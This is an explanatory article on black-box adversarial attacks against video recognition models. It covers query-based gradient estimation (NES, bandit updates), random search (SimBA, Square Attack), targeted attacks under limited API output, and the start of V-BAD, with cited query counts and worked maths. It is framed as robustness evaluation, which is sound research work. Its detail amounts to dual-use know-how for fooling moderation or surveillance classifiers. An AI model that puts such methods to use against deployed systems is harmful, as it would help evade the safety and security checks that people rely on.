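# Black-box adversarial attacks on video recognition models

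## Video classifiers and attackers who see only the output

A video classifier takes a short clip and returns a label for what happens in it, such as "bowling" or "shaking hands", usually with a score for each possible label. As with still-image classifiers, small, deliberate changes to the pixel values, often too small for a viewer to notice, can make the model return a wrong label. The altered clip is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is called the perturbation. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and searches for an adversarial example by sending clips to the model and using only the outputs it returns.

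Most early research was on images. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) proposed what was, to their knowledge, the first black-box attack framework for video. Later groups have mostly tried to do the same with fewer queries, where each query means sending the model one clip and receiving one answer.

The people who publish these attacks generally present them as tests. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025), from Hewlett Packard Labs, offers its attack as a way to evaluate a model. *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich and colleagues, 2021) came from the University of California, Riverside, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *VCR-Bench*, an open-source test suite, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) mention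 that an attacker might want to get a video past content moderation or change the action that a surveillance system recognises, while the clip still looks normal to a person. Anyone who relies on a classifier for either job therefore has reason to test how hard it is to fool. All three groups experimented on research models and public datasets, so their results are evidence of what is possible, not of attacks on working systems.

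### From a video file to a label

The model receives a clip as an array of numbers representing $N$ frames, each $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide, with $C$ colour channels (three, for red, green and blue). Its last layer produces one score for each of its $K$ classes. The softmax function usually scales these scores to be positive and sum to one, so people read them as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest score.

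In the pipeline that Plinskiy and colleagues describe, software decodes the video, samples one or more clips, resizes, crops and normalises the frames, runs the classifier on each clip, and combines the clip scores into one label for the video. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) averaged the predictions for ten clips per video. On a large set of sports videos, their best model's top-label accuracy rose from 46.1% for single clips to 61.1% for whole videos. Because the clip scores are combined, an attack that changes one clip's label may not change the video's label.

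The number of frames matters too. In *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, Carreira and Zisserman (2017) reported 71.1% accuracy on whole videos from the Kinetics dataset for the colour-only version of their I3D model. Jiang and colleagues tested I3D on 64-frame snippets from the same dataset and got 64.71%. They attributed the gap mainly to the missing frames. A robustness figure for I3D is therefore specific to the clip length and sampling method used.

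### The models researchers attack

The simplest way to classify a video is to run an image classifier on every frame and average the results. This ignores the order of the frames, so it cannot distinguish opening a door from closing one, as Carreira and Zisserman point out. Video models differ mainly in how they take that order into account.

One family of video classifiers puts a recurrent network on top of an image network. The image network, usually a convolutional one that slides small learned filters across the picture, turns each frame into a list of features. The recurrent network, typically an LSTM (long short-term memory), processes those lists in order and carries a running state from one frame to the next. Jiang and colleagues attacked a model of this type that took one frame in every five as input.

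Another family extends the filters through time. A three-dimensional filter moves along the time axis as well as across the image, so its output is another stack that preserves the order of events. A two-dimensional filter that covers the whole stack of frames outputs a single image, which loses that order after the first layer. C3D, built by Tran and colleagues, has eight convolutional layers of 3×3×3 filters and takes 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels. I3D starts from a trained image network. It repeats each $N \times N$ filter $N$ times along the time axis and divides the weights by $N$, so that a video made of one repeated picture gets the same response as the picture did. The full version of I3D adds a second network that takes optical flow, an estimate of the motion between frames, but Jiang and colleagues attacked only the colour network.

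Video transformers are the newest of the three families. They cut the clip into patches and use attention, which computes each patch's representation from the other patches, using weights based on their content. Plinskiy and colleagues cover 30 classifiers, including the transformers TimeSformer, ViViT, MViTv2 and Video Swin. Research on query attacks has been slower to adopt transformers. Li and colleagues attacked C3D, I3D, SlowFast and TPN in 2021, and Ramesh Babu and colleagues attacked TSM, TSN, C3D and SlowFast in 2025. These are all convolutional networks, so the query counts from these studies may not apply to transformers.

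### The datasets

Four public collections of labelled clips come up again and again.

| Dataset | Classes | Clips | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 101 | 13,320 | Actions in user-uploaded videos, 27 hours in all |
| HMDB-51 | 51 | 6,849 | Actions in films and web videos |
| Kinetics-400 | 400 | 306,245 (in 2017) | Actions in YouTube videos, about 10 seconds per clip |
| Jester | 27 | 148,092 | Hand gestures, about 3 seconds per clip |

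Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012), in *UCF101*, built the first of these from realistic footage with moving cameras and cluttered backgrounds. Its clips are less varied than their number suggests. According to Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, the clips come from only about 2,500 distinct videos, and seven come from one video of the same person brushing their hair. Their own dataset, Kinetics, takes each clip from a different video.

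Even the dataset sizes vary somewhat by source and date. The figure for HMDB-51 above comes from Serre Lab's *HMDB51* page, while Kay and colleagues give 6,766. Kinetics-400 had at least 400 clips in every class when it was released. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) reports that by October 2020 the average was 683 clips per class and the smallest class had 303. That makes roughly 273,000 clips in total, down from 306,000. The dataset is a list of links to YouTube videos, some of which disappear over time, so two papers that use Kinetics-400 may have used different clips.

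Jester differs from the other datasets because its gestures look much alike in any single frame. A model can only tell "sliding hand left" from similar gestures by the motion, so an attack on Jester has to disturb the model's handling of motion and not just its recognition of objects and backgrounds. Li and colleagues chose the dataset for this reason. *The Jester Dataset* (Materzynska, Berger and colleagues, 2019) reports 5,331,312 frames, or 36 per clip. Qualcomm, which distributes the data, stores the frames at a height of 100 pixels.

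### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $x$ for the original clip, $y$ for its correct label and $x'$ for the altered clip. The attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{x'} \; \ell_{\text{adv}}(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The constraint limits the perturbation's L-infinity norm, $\|x' - x\|_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single value in the clip. Every pixel of every frame may change by up to $\varepsilon$, the maximum allowed. The bounds in the literature are similar but not equal. Jiang and colleagues allow 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 12.75 steps on the usual 0-to-255 pixel scale. Li and colleagues allow 10 steps, and Plinskiy and colleagues allow 8 in their white-box tests. A larger bound lets the attacker change the clip more, so success rates at different bounds are not directly comparable.

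The adversarial loss $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ depends on the attacker's goal, but it can be built from the ordinary classification loss $\ell(x', y)$, which grows as the model's score for class $y$ falls. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, so it minimises $\ell_{\text{adv}}(x') = -\ell(x', y)$, where $y$ is the correct class, to lower that class's score. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label $y_t$, so it minimises $\ell_{\text{adv}}(x') = \ell(x', y_t)$ to raise the score of $y_t$. In practice, the attacker doesn't need to reach the true minimum and can stop as soon as the model outputs a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, $y_t$.

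How an attacker minimises the loss depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute the gradient of the loss exactly. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each value in the clip would help. The attacker moves each value slightly in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the bound, and repeats. An attacker with black-box access can't compute the gradient and has two other options.

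A transfer attack uses white-box access to another model, the surrogate, to make an adversarial example, then tries it on the target. This takes few or no queries, but Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) note in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that adversarial examples made on a surrogate do not always transfer, especially targeted ones. A query attack submits many altered inputs to the target itself and uses the outputs to choose the next ones, usually by estimating the gradient. Jiang and colleagues combine the two approaches by taking a rough perturbation from public image models and correcting it with queries to the video model.

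Query attacks also need a query budget, the number of queries after which the tester counts the attack as failed. Jiang and colleagues set it at 300,000, while Li and colleagues allow 60,000 for untargeted attacks and 200,000 for targeted ones.

### What the answers contain

"Black-box" covers very different situations because APIs (the interfaces through which outside software calls a model) differ in how much of the model's output they return. In an invented example, a model scores a clip of bowling at 0.81 for bowling and 0.06 for archery. The attacker changes the clip slightly and sends it again, and the scores are now 0.79 and 0.07.

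If the API returns all the scores, the attacker can calculate the loss for any class. The attacker can query two videos that differ by a small change and measure how steeply that change lowers the score for the true class, such as bowling, and raises the score for a target class, such as archery. Repeating this for enough different changes gives an estimate of the gradient for an untargeted or a targeted attack.

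Suppose the API returns only the top label and its score. An untargeted attacker can still see the score for bowling fall from 0.81 to 0.79, and this is enough because the correct class stays on top until the attack succeeds. A targeted attack is harder, since the score for archery is hidden until archery becomes the top label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start with a real input that the model already assigns to the target class and move it step by step towards the original, keeping the target class as the top label. Jiang and colleagues do the same with video. The attacker must therefore have at least one clip that the model assigns to the target class, which is easy to find for public action categories. Some APIs return the top five or ten classes with scores. The same method works there with fewer constraints, because the target class only has to stay among the returned classes.

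An API that returns only the label would return "bowling" both times, so the attacker would learn nothing from the comparison. Ilyas and colleagues build a substitute for the score by adding random noise to many copies of the current input, submitting them all, and counting how often the target label comes back. An input that keeps the target label under noise probably lies well inside that class's region, and one that keeps it only occasionally lies near the edge. This takes a whole batch of queries for each input. On an image classifier, their targeted attacks took a median of 11,550 queries with all scores, 49,624 with the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with the label alone.

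In that experiment, hiding the scores increased the median number of queries more than two hundredfold, but the attack still worked on 90% of the images. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of at least $2.40 per thousand queries for one commercial image service in 2018. At that rate, the smallest of the three median query counts would cost about $28 and the largest about $6,500.

### How much larger is a clip than a picture?

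A gradient has one component for every value in the input, so a larger input gives an attacker more to estimate. Jiang and colleagues write that videos often have about a hundred times as many dimensions as images, and that black-box attacks on them generally need about a hundred times as many queries.

The first claim is easy to check. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Thirty-two such frames have 4,816,896, which is 32 times as many, or one and a half orders of magnitude more. The table repeats the calculation for other inputs and also compares them with a 32 by 32 pixel image from CIFAR-10, a common test set.

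| Input | Values | Compared with a 224×224 image | Compared with a CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.02 times | 1 |
| 224×224 image | 150,528 | 1 | 49 times |
| C3D clip, 16 frames of 112×112 | 602,112 | 4 times | 196 times |
| 32 frames of 224×224 | 4,816,896 | 32 times | 1,568 times |
| I3D training clip, 64 frames of 224×224 | 9,633,792 | 64 times | 3,136 times |
| I3D test video, 250 frames of 224×224 | 37,632,000 | 250 times | 12,250 times |

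At equal resolution, a video is "two orders of magnitude" larger than an image only if it has at least a hundred frames. The 250 frames that Carreira and Zisserman use for testing far exceed that number. The 32-frame and 64-frame snippets in Jiang and colleagues' own experiments fall short of it, if the frames are the usual size for I3D. C3D's clips are only four times the size of a standard image, although they are about two hundred times the size of a CIFAR-10 picture. The statement is a fair rule of thumb for long clips but an exaggeration for several of the models that researchers attack.

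The claim about queries is weaker still. It would hold for an attacker who probed every value separately, since one gradient estimate for the 32-frame clip would then take at least 4.8 million queries, sixteen times Jiang and colleagues' entire budget. But they also tested an attack that estimates the gradient value by value from random directions, with no shortcut for video, and its successful targeted runs averaged between about 63,000 and 160,000 queries. That is roughly one to three times the median that Ilyas and colleagues needed on images with the same kind of output. The comparison is loose, because it sets averages over successful runs against a median, and up to 40% of the runs failed on one of the video models. Even so, a hundredfold gap would be hard to miss. Attacking video does take more queries, but the number of input values is a poor guide to how many more, because an attacker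 can make progress with a very rough estimate of the gradient.

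## Estimating a gradient by querying the model

A score-based query attack follows the same loop as a white-box attack, but it estimates the gradient from the model's outputs instead of computing it from the weights. Each iteration has four steps.

1. The attacker queries the model at several points close to the current clip $x'$.
2. From the scores, the attacker computes the loss at each point and combines the differences into a gradient estimate $\hat g$.
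3. Every value in the clip moves by a fixed amount $\alpha$, in the direction opposite to the sign of its component in $\hat g$, which should lower the loss.
4. A projection cuts back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or has left the valid range.

In symbols, with $\Pi_\varepsilon$ for the projection,

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x' - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)\big).$$

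The loop ends when the model returns a label the attacker wants or the query budget runs out.

The step uses only the signs of $\hat g$ because the L-infinity bound limits each value separately and by the same amount. Moving every value by the full $\alpha$ in the direction that reduces the loss therefore lowers a linear loss more than any other step of that size. Ilyas and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01 under a bound of 0.05, so five steps in one direction take a value to its limit.

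### Choosing the loss

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the model's probability for the correct class. An untargeted attacker who uses it minimises $\log p_y$. The main alternative is the margin between the correct class and the runner-up,

$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k ,$$

where the $z$ values are logits, the raw scores before softmax. The margin is positive while the model is right and negative once it is wrong. For a targeted attack the roles change, and the attacker lowers the gap between the best other class and the target.

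An attacker can still compute the margin when an API returns probabilities, because each log-probability is the logit minus the same constant, which cancels in the difference: $z_y - z_k = \log p_y - \log p_k$. In the earlier bowling example, where archery was the runner-up, the scores 0.81 and 0.06 give a margin of 2.60. After the small change, the scores are 0.79 and 0.07, and the margin is 2.42. If an API returns only the top class and its score, the attacker can't compute this loss and has to use $p_y$ alone.

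The choice of loss can make a large difference to an attack's success rate and query count. *Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) compares losses for the same untargeted attack on I3D, using one clip from each of 30 UCF-101 classes. The attack succeeded on 80% of the clips with cross-entropy, taking 17,362 queries on average, and on all of them with the logit margin, taking 6,876. On Kinetics-400 the gap in queries was much smaller, with 3,452 for cross-entropy and 2,423 for the logit margin.

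In their UCF-101 averages, Zhang and colleagues count each failed clip at the full budget of 60,000 queries. With the cross-entropy loss, 20% of clips failed, which adds 12,000 queries to the average. The successful runs averaged about 6,700 queries, no more than the margin loss needed. The margin loss mostly helped with clips on which cross-entropy failed. One likely reason is that cross-entropy flattens out when the model is confident. At $p_y = 0.999$ it changes only a thousandth as fast as the logit does, so the differences between queries become hard to measure.

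### Finite differences

The most direct way to measure a gradient is to change one value at a time. If $e_i$ is the direction that changes only value $i$, and $\delta$ is a small distance, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{\ell(x+\delta e_i)-\ell(x)}{\delta} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{\ell(x+\delta e_i)-\ell(x-\delta e_i)}{2\delta}.$$

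The one-sided version on the left reuses $\ell(x)$ and takes $d+1$ queries for $d$ values. The two-sided version takes $2d$ queries but is more accurate, because the error from the curvature of the loss is the same on both sides and cancels. In both versions, a smaller $\delta$ gives a better approximation until the difference is small compared with the rounding and noise in the scores.

*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) reports that a single one-sided estimate of the gradient takes 268,204 queries for Inception v3, an image classifier with 268,203 input values. An attack needs many gradients, and a video clip has even more input values, so this method is infeasible for video.

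The same formulas work along any direction $u$, not just along single values. They then give the slope of the loss in that direction, which equals the inner product $u \cdot g$ with the gradient $g$. One pair of queries can therefore give a little information about every value.

### Random directions in pairs

Natural evolution strategies (NES) uses this fact. The attacker draws $k$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$, each a list of $d$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For each direction the attacker queries the model a short distance $\sigma$ to either side of the clip, multiplies the direction by the difference in loss, and averages the results:

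$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2k\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[\ell(x+\sigma u_i)-\ell(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i .$$

A direction along which the loss rises steeply gets a large positive weight, and a direction along which it falls gets a negative weight, so the average points toward higher loss. NES estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average of $\ell(x+\sigma u)$ over points drawn from a distribution centred on $x$. Moving the centre changes each point's probability density in proportion to $u/\sigma$, so the gradient of the average is $\frac{1}{\sigma}\mathbb{E}[\ell(x+\sigma u)\,u]$, which the attacker can estimate from loss values alone.

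Querying only one side of each direction would also give the right gradient on average, but it would add a lot of noise. The loss at $x$, which is the same for every direction and usually much larger than the differences, would multiply every random direction. Subtracting the losses of the two queries in a pair removes it.

Jiang and colleagues compared NES and finite differences inside their video attack on 20 UCF-101 classes. NES succeeded on all the clips, with an average of 49,797 queries, while finite differences succeeded on 70% and averaged 61,585 queries on those successes. To keep the number of queries per step similar, the researchers used a different number of patches (groups of pixels that move together) for finite differences, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the estimator.

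### A worked example with three values

Suppose an input has three values, the loss is linear, and its true gradient is $(3, -1, 2)$. The attacker doesn't know the gradient but can measure two-sided differences. To keep the arithmetic simple, the directions here contain only 1 and −1.

| Direction | Difference | Weighted direction | Average so far | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1) | 6 | (6, −6, 6) | (6, −6, 6) | 2 |
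| (1, 1, 1) | 4 | (4, 4, 4) | (5, −1, 5) | 4 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (3.3, −0.7, 3.3) | 6 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | −2 | (2, −2, −2) | (3, −1, 2) | 8 |

The first difference is $3 \times 1 + (-1) \times (-1) + 2 \times 1 = 6$, and the others are computed the same way. After four queries the estimate is $(5, -1, 5)$. Its third component is much too large, but all three signs are right, so the sign step is the same as the true gradient's. This step lowers the loss by $\alpha(3+1+2) = 6\alpha$.

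The order of the draws was lucky. Had the attacker drawn $(1,1,1)$ and $(-1,1,1)$ first, the average would have been $(3, 1, 1)$, with the wrong sign on the second value. The step would still have lowered the loss by $4\alpha$, because the mistake fell on the smallest component. The sign of a small component is the easiest to get wrong, but an error there also reduces the step's effect the least.

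After eight queries the estimate is exact. For any two positions, the products of their entries add up to zero across the four directions, so each component of the estimate is unaffected by the gradient's other components. With random directions, these sums are zero only on average, so some error from the other components remains.

NES has no advantage with three values, since one-sided finite differences recover this gradient exactly from four queries. With millions of values, an attacker using finite differences learns how to change at most 99 of them from 100 queries, while 100 NES queries give a poor estimate for every value.

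### How accuracy falls with dimension

The usual measure of a gradient estimate is its cosine with the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. We can calculate this cosine for NES by assuming that the differences are exact and the true gradient $g$ has length 1. The estimate is then $\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (u_i \cdot g)\,u_i$, which splits into a part along $g$ and a part perpendicular to it.

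- Along $g$, the estimate is the average of $k$ squared standard normal draws, which is about 1.
- In each of the $d-1$ perpendicular directions, it is the average of $k$ products of two independent draws. These have mean 0 and variance 1, so their average has variance $1/k$. Over all the perpendicular directions, the squared length of the error is about $(d-1)/k$.

The cosine is the part along $g$ divided by the total length:

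$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(d-1)/k}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{k+d}} .$$

| Input | Values | 50 directions (100 queries) | 5,000 directions (10,000 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 224×224 image | 150,528 | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| C3D clip | 602,112 | 0.0091 | 0.091 |
| 32 frames of 224×224 | 4,816,896 | 0.0032 | 0.032 |
| 250 frames of 224×224 | 37,632,000 | 0.0012 | 0.012 |

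When $k$ is small compared with $d$, doubling the cosine takes four times as many queries. To reach a cosine of 0.5, the attacker needs $d/3$ directions, or 3.2 million queries for the 32-frame clip.

Measurements on a real video model agree with this. Jiang and colleagues computed the true gradient for 50 UCF-101 clips and compared it with the estimates from several attacks. Their version of plain NES used 96 queries (48 pairs) per step, and the cosine similarity between its estimate and the true gradient was 0.0030. The formula gives 0.0032 for 32 frames, assuming each was 224 by 224 pixels. The best attack they tested reached only 0.0047.

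Combining the query results in a better way would not help much. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry compared NES with least squares, which finds the shortest gradient consistent with all the measured slopes, and proved that least squares is optimal when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. The cosine between the least-squares estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, against $\sqrt{k/(k+d)}$ for NES. The two are almost identical when $k$ is far below $d$, because random directions in a space of that size are nearly perpendicular. To do better with the same number of queries, an attacker needs prior knowledge of the gradient.

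### Why such a poor estimate is enough

Jiang and colleagues' plain NES attack fooled I3D on 98% of the UCF-101 clips in untargeted attacks, even though the cosine between the estimated and true gradients was only 0.003. The attack works because a clip has so many values that a tiny advantage on each adds up.

For the 32-frame clip with 48 pairs of queries, assuming for simplicity that every component of the gradient has the same size, each component of the estimate has the right sign with a probability of about 50.13%. Over 4.8 million values, that gives about 12,000 more right signs than wrong ones. Chance alone would produce a surplus or deficit of around 2,200, so almost every step lowers the loss. Two-sided finite differences would have changed only 48 values with the same 96 queries.

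The general formula makes the role of dimension clearer. For a linear loss, a sign step based on $k$ pairs lowers the loss by about

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi}}\;\|g\|_2 ,$$

where $\|g\|_2$ is the ordinary length of the gradient. The number of values $d$ has dropped out. More values make the estimate less accurate, but they also make the step longer, since every value moves by $\alpha$, and the two effects cancel. Larger inputs can still cost more queries if the same sensitivity is spread over more values, because that makes $\|g\|_2$ smaller.

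In the equal-sized example, one noisy step lowers the loss about 0.25% as much as an exact step would. Around 400 noisy steps, or 38,000 queries, therefore match one exact step, which would take 4.8 million queries with finite differences. This estimate ignores the perturbation bound, which stops values from moving past their limits.

The errors in the estimates also differ from step to step and partly cancel, while the correct parts add up. In untargeted attacks on I3D with UCF-101 clips, plain NES took 11,571 queries on average, or about 120 steps. If the gradient had stayed the same, combining all those queries would have given an estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.035 to the true gradient. The gradient changes as the attack alters the clip, so the real figure was probably lower.

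A perturbation can fool an image classifier even when most of its signs are random. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested this by taking the true gradient, keeping the right sign on a random 20% of the values and setting the rest at random. One step with a bound of 0.05 then fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images. A 20% share of known signs is still far more than a single NES estimate provides on video, so the attack has to make up the difference through repetition.

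### Carrying the estimate from one step to the next

Plain NES starts each estimate from scratch, which wastes queries if the gradient has hardly changed. On ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found that the true gradients at successive steps of an NES attack typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They therefore keep a running estimate $v$ and correct it with two queries at each step. Their method draws on bandit optimisation, which studies how to choose actions repeatedly when only the loss from the chosen action is visible.

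At each step, the attacker draws one random direction $u$ and tilts the running estimate slightly towards it and slightly away from it, giving $v+\delta u$ and $v-\delta u$. The attacker then queries the model a short distance $\eta$ along each of the two and updates the estimate according to the difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{\ell_{\text{adv}}\big(x'+\eta(v+\delta u)\big)-\ell_{\text{adv}}\big(x'+\eta(v-\delta u)\big)}{2\delta\eta}\,u, \qquad v \leftarrow v+\beta\Delta .$$

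If the loss rises more along $v+\delta u$, then $u$ points partly toward higher loss, and the update adds some of $u$ to $v$. Otherwise, the update subtracts some of $u$. The attacker then moves the clip a step against $v$ and draws a new direction.

When the loss is close to linear over these short distances, $v$ cancels out of the difference and $\Delta$ is $(u \cdot g)\,u$, a one-pair NES estimate. The bandit update then amounts to NES with its pairs spread over many steps instead of collected at one point. The attack can update the clip after every two queries, and old measurements stay useful as long as the gradient hasn't changed much.

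The update printed in *Prior Convictions* adds a term that it should subtract, given the paper's definition of the loss. Zhang and colleagues subtract the term, so the signs are worth checking when reimplementing the method.

For an L-infinity bound, the original method uses a different update that keeps every component of $v$ between −1 and 1. It treats $p = (v+1)/2$ as a degree of belief that the component is positive, and multiplies the odds up or down after each measurement:

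$$p \leftarrow \frac{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}+(1-p)\,e^{-\beta\Delta}} .$$

On Inception v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries and an L-infinity bound, the running estimate cut the failure rate from 22.2% with NES to 11.6%. The average number of queries was similar, at 1,735 for NES and 1,781 for the bandit update, but these averages cover only successful attacks, and the bandit update also succeeded on harder images. On the images where NES succeeded, the bandit update averaged 1,214 queries. Adding the further assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients reduced the failure rate to 4.6%.

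Zhang and colleagues extended both methods to video and ran untargeted attacks on I3D with a bound of 0.03. They used three of the datasets introduced earlier and Something-Something V2, which contains 220,847 clips of people handling objects.

| Dataset | NES: average queries (success) | Bandit: average queries (success) |
|---|---|---|
| Something-Something V2 | 11,552 (87.0%) | 968 (100%) |
| HMDB-51 | 13,237 (84.3%) | 4,549 (99.8%) |
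| Kinetics-400 | 11,423 (89.3%) | 3,697 (99.0%) |
| UCF-101 | 23,531 (69.2%) | 10,590 (89.1%) |

These averages again count each failure as 60,000 queries. Without the failures, the UCF-101 averages fall to roughly 7,300 and 4,500, so the bandit method's advantage on that dataset comes as much from succeeding more often as from finishing sooner.

Their own attack keeps the two-query update but draws directions that follow the motion in the clip. It uses a third query at each step to check whether the label has changed, so the budget of 60,000 queries allows 20,000 steps. Each step moves every value by 0.025, most of the 0.03 allowed, so a value is usually at one limit or the other and switches when its component in $v$ changes sign. Steps this large would mostly follow noise if each used a fresh NES estimate, but they work here because the running estimate changes slowly.

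### Searching without a gradient

An attacker can also skip estimating the gradient and instead try small changes, keeping those that lower the loss. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) proposed a very short algorithm of this kind, SimBA, in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. SimBA picks a direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular ones, such as the individual pixel values, and adds a small multiple of it to the image. It keeps the change if the probability of the correct class falls. Otherwise, it tries subtracting the same amount, and if that also fails, it discards the direction and tries another.

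In the three-value example, adding to the first value raises the loss, so SimBA subtracts instead (two queries). Adding to the second value lowers the loss (one query). The third value, like the first, needs a subtraction (two queries). After these five queries, SimBA has made the same move as the sign step. If the first guess is right half the time, an update takes 1.5 queries on average. Guo and colleagues measured between 1.4 and 1.5.

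SimBA limits the perturbation's L2 norm, which is its ordinary length. Because the directions are perpendicular, $T$ steps of size $s$ give a perturbation no longer than $s\sqrt{T}$. On ImageNet, the median untargeted attack took 944 queries with single pixel values and 582 with low-frequency wave patterns. The waves needed fewer queries because either adding or subtracting a random wave lowered the correct class's probability 98% of the time, compared with 73% for a single pixel value. For targeted attacks, the medians were 7,038 with pixel values and 4,854 with waves, but the waves failed on about 2.5% of the images. These counts don't apply under the L-infinity bounds used for video. With single pixel values, one SimBA step changes a value by 0.2, which is four times the usual limit of 0.05.

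*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses a random search suited to the L-infinity bound. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each colour channel shifted by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random. In each round it picks a square at a random position, sets the perturbation inside it to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ for each colour, and queries the model once. It keeps the new square only if the margin loss falls. Unlike SimBA, it can reverse an earlier choice, since a later square may cover the same pixels. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, from about 50 pixels wide to 3 over 10,000 queries on a 224 by 224 image.

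The shape matters because a convolutional filter responds most strongly when the change fills its whole window, and a square contains more complete windows than any other shape of the same area. With 3×3 filters, a 6×6 square contains 16 complete windows, a 4×9 rectangle 14 and a 3×12 strip 10. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed scattered pixels independently, the attack on a ResNet-50 took 401 queries on average, compared with 73 when they used squares with one sign per colour. Using the stripes instead of a random start cut the median from 26 queries to 11.

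In tests with a bound of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, Square Attack averaged 197 queries on Inception v3 and failed on 0.3% of the images, while the bandit method averaged 957 and failed on 3.4%. On another network, VGG-16, Square Attack's median was one query, so the opening stripes were enough for at least half of the successful attacks. These tests used images and compared Square Attack with the attacks available at the time. The stripes and squares exploit two-dimensional filters, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many queries the same search would need on a video network.

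Random search is also useful for testing defences. Some defences make the loss flat or erratic close to the input, a problem known as gradient masking. An attacker then learns very little from small differences in the loss, and the model looks more robust than it is. Square Attack depends much less on the slope at any one point because it makes changes as large as the bound allows. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried several attacks, with an L2 bound of 2.5, on a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist L-infinity perturbations. Accuracy fell to 36.0% under a white-box gradient attack with 100 restarts, 32.4% under the bandit method, and 2.4% under a single run of Square Attack with up to 10,000 queries.

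### Starting a targeted attack from the target class

All these methods depend on measuring changes in the loss. When the API returns only the top label and its score, a targeted attacker therefore has to start from a clip of the target class, for which the API returns the target's score.

The attacker begins with a loose bound around the original and gradually tightens it. Suppose a pixel value is 0.2 in the original and 0.9 in the starting clip. A bound of 0.5 lowers it to 0.7, and a bound of 0.05 eventually lowers it to 0.25. Each reduction makes the clip look more like the original but tends to lower the target class's score, so the attacker takes gradient steps between reductions to raise the score again. The attack succeeds if the target class still has the highest score when the bound reaches its final value.

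The bound can't shrink too fast, because the attacker again loses its signal about the target as soon as the target is no longer the top label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore check the label before accepting a step. If the target is no longer on top, they try smaller steps, and if those fail, they loosen the bound slightly and tighten it more slowly from then on. They start the bound at 0.5 and reduce it by at most 0.001 at a time, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 450 reductions. With 50 or more queries for each gradient estimate, those reductions take at least 22,500 queries. That is almost half the median of 49,624 they reported for this kind of access, so a large part of the extra queries comes from tightening the bound slowly.

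The video version by Jiang and colleagues starts from a bound of 1, which allows any clip. It halves the step size when more than half of the attempts lose the target class. After 100 failed attempts to reduce the bound, it halves the rate of tightening. The random queries inside each NES estimate can also lose the target class. These queries have no usable score, so the attack assigns them the worst loss in the batch, which steers the estimate away from them.

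Targeted attacks therefore needed many more queries. Across the two models and three datasets, plain NES used between 9 and 79 times as many for a successful targeted attack as for a successful untargeted one. To avoid losing the target class, the targeted attacks also used a search distance $\sigma$ of $10^{-6}$, compared with $10^{-3}$ for untargeted ones. One step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale is about 0.004, so an ordinary video file cannot reliably record either distance, and the targeted one would be lost in rounding. The published query counts therefore apply to a model that accepts clips as unrounded numbers, and they are unlikely to be reproducible with the same settings on a system that accepts only encoded video.

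## Using the structure of video to save queries

NES treats a clip as a long list of unrelated numbers. To use fewer queries, an attacker needs some idea of what the gradient looks like before estimating it. In video, single frames look like photographs, neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object, and objects move across many pixels at once. Three attacks from 2019 to 2021 use these regularities to choose better search directions. V-BAD takes its directions from image classifiers, the motion-excited sampler uses the movement in the clip to shape them, and GEO-TRAP makes them by shifting and resizing one frame of noise. All three need the model's scores and were tested on the convolutional and recurrent networks of that period.

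### V-BAD: directions borrowed from image models

V-BAD, an attack that Jiang and colleagues published in 2019, uses gradients from an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Anyone can download such a classifier and compute its gradients exactly, without querying the target video model. If the video model responds to similar visual patterns, those gradients should show which pixel changes belong together.

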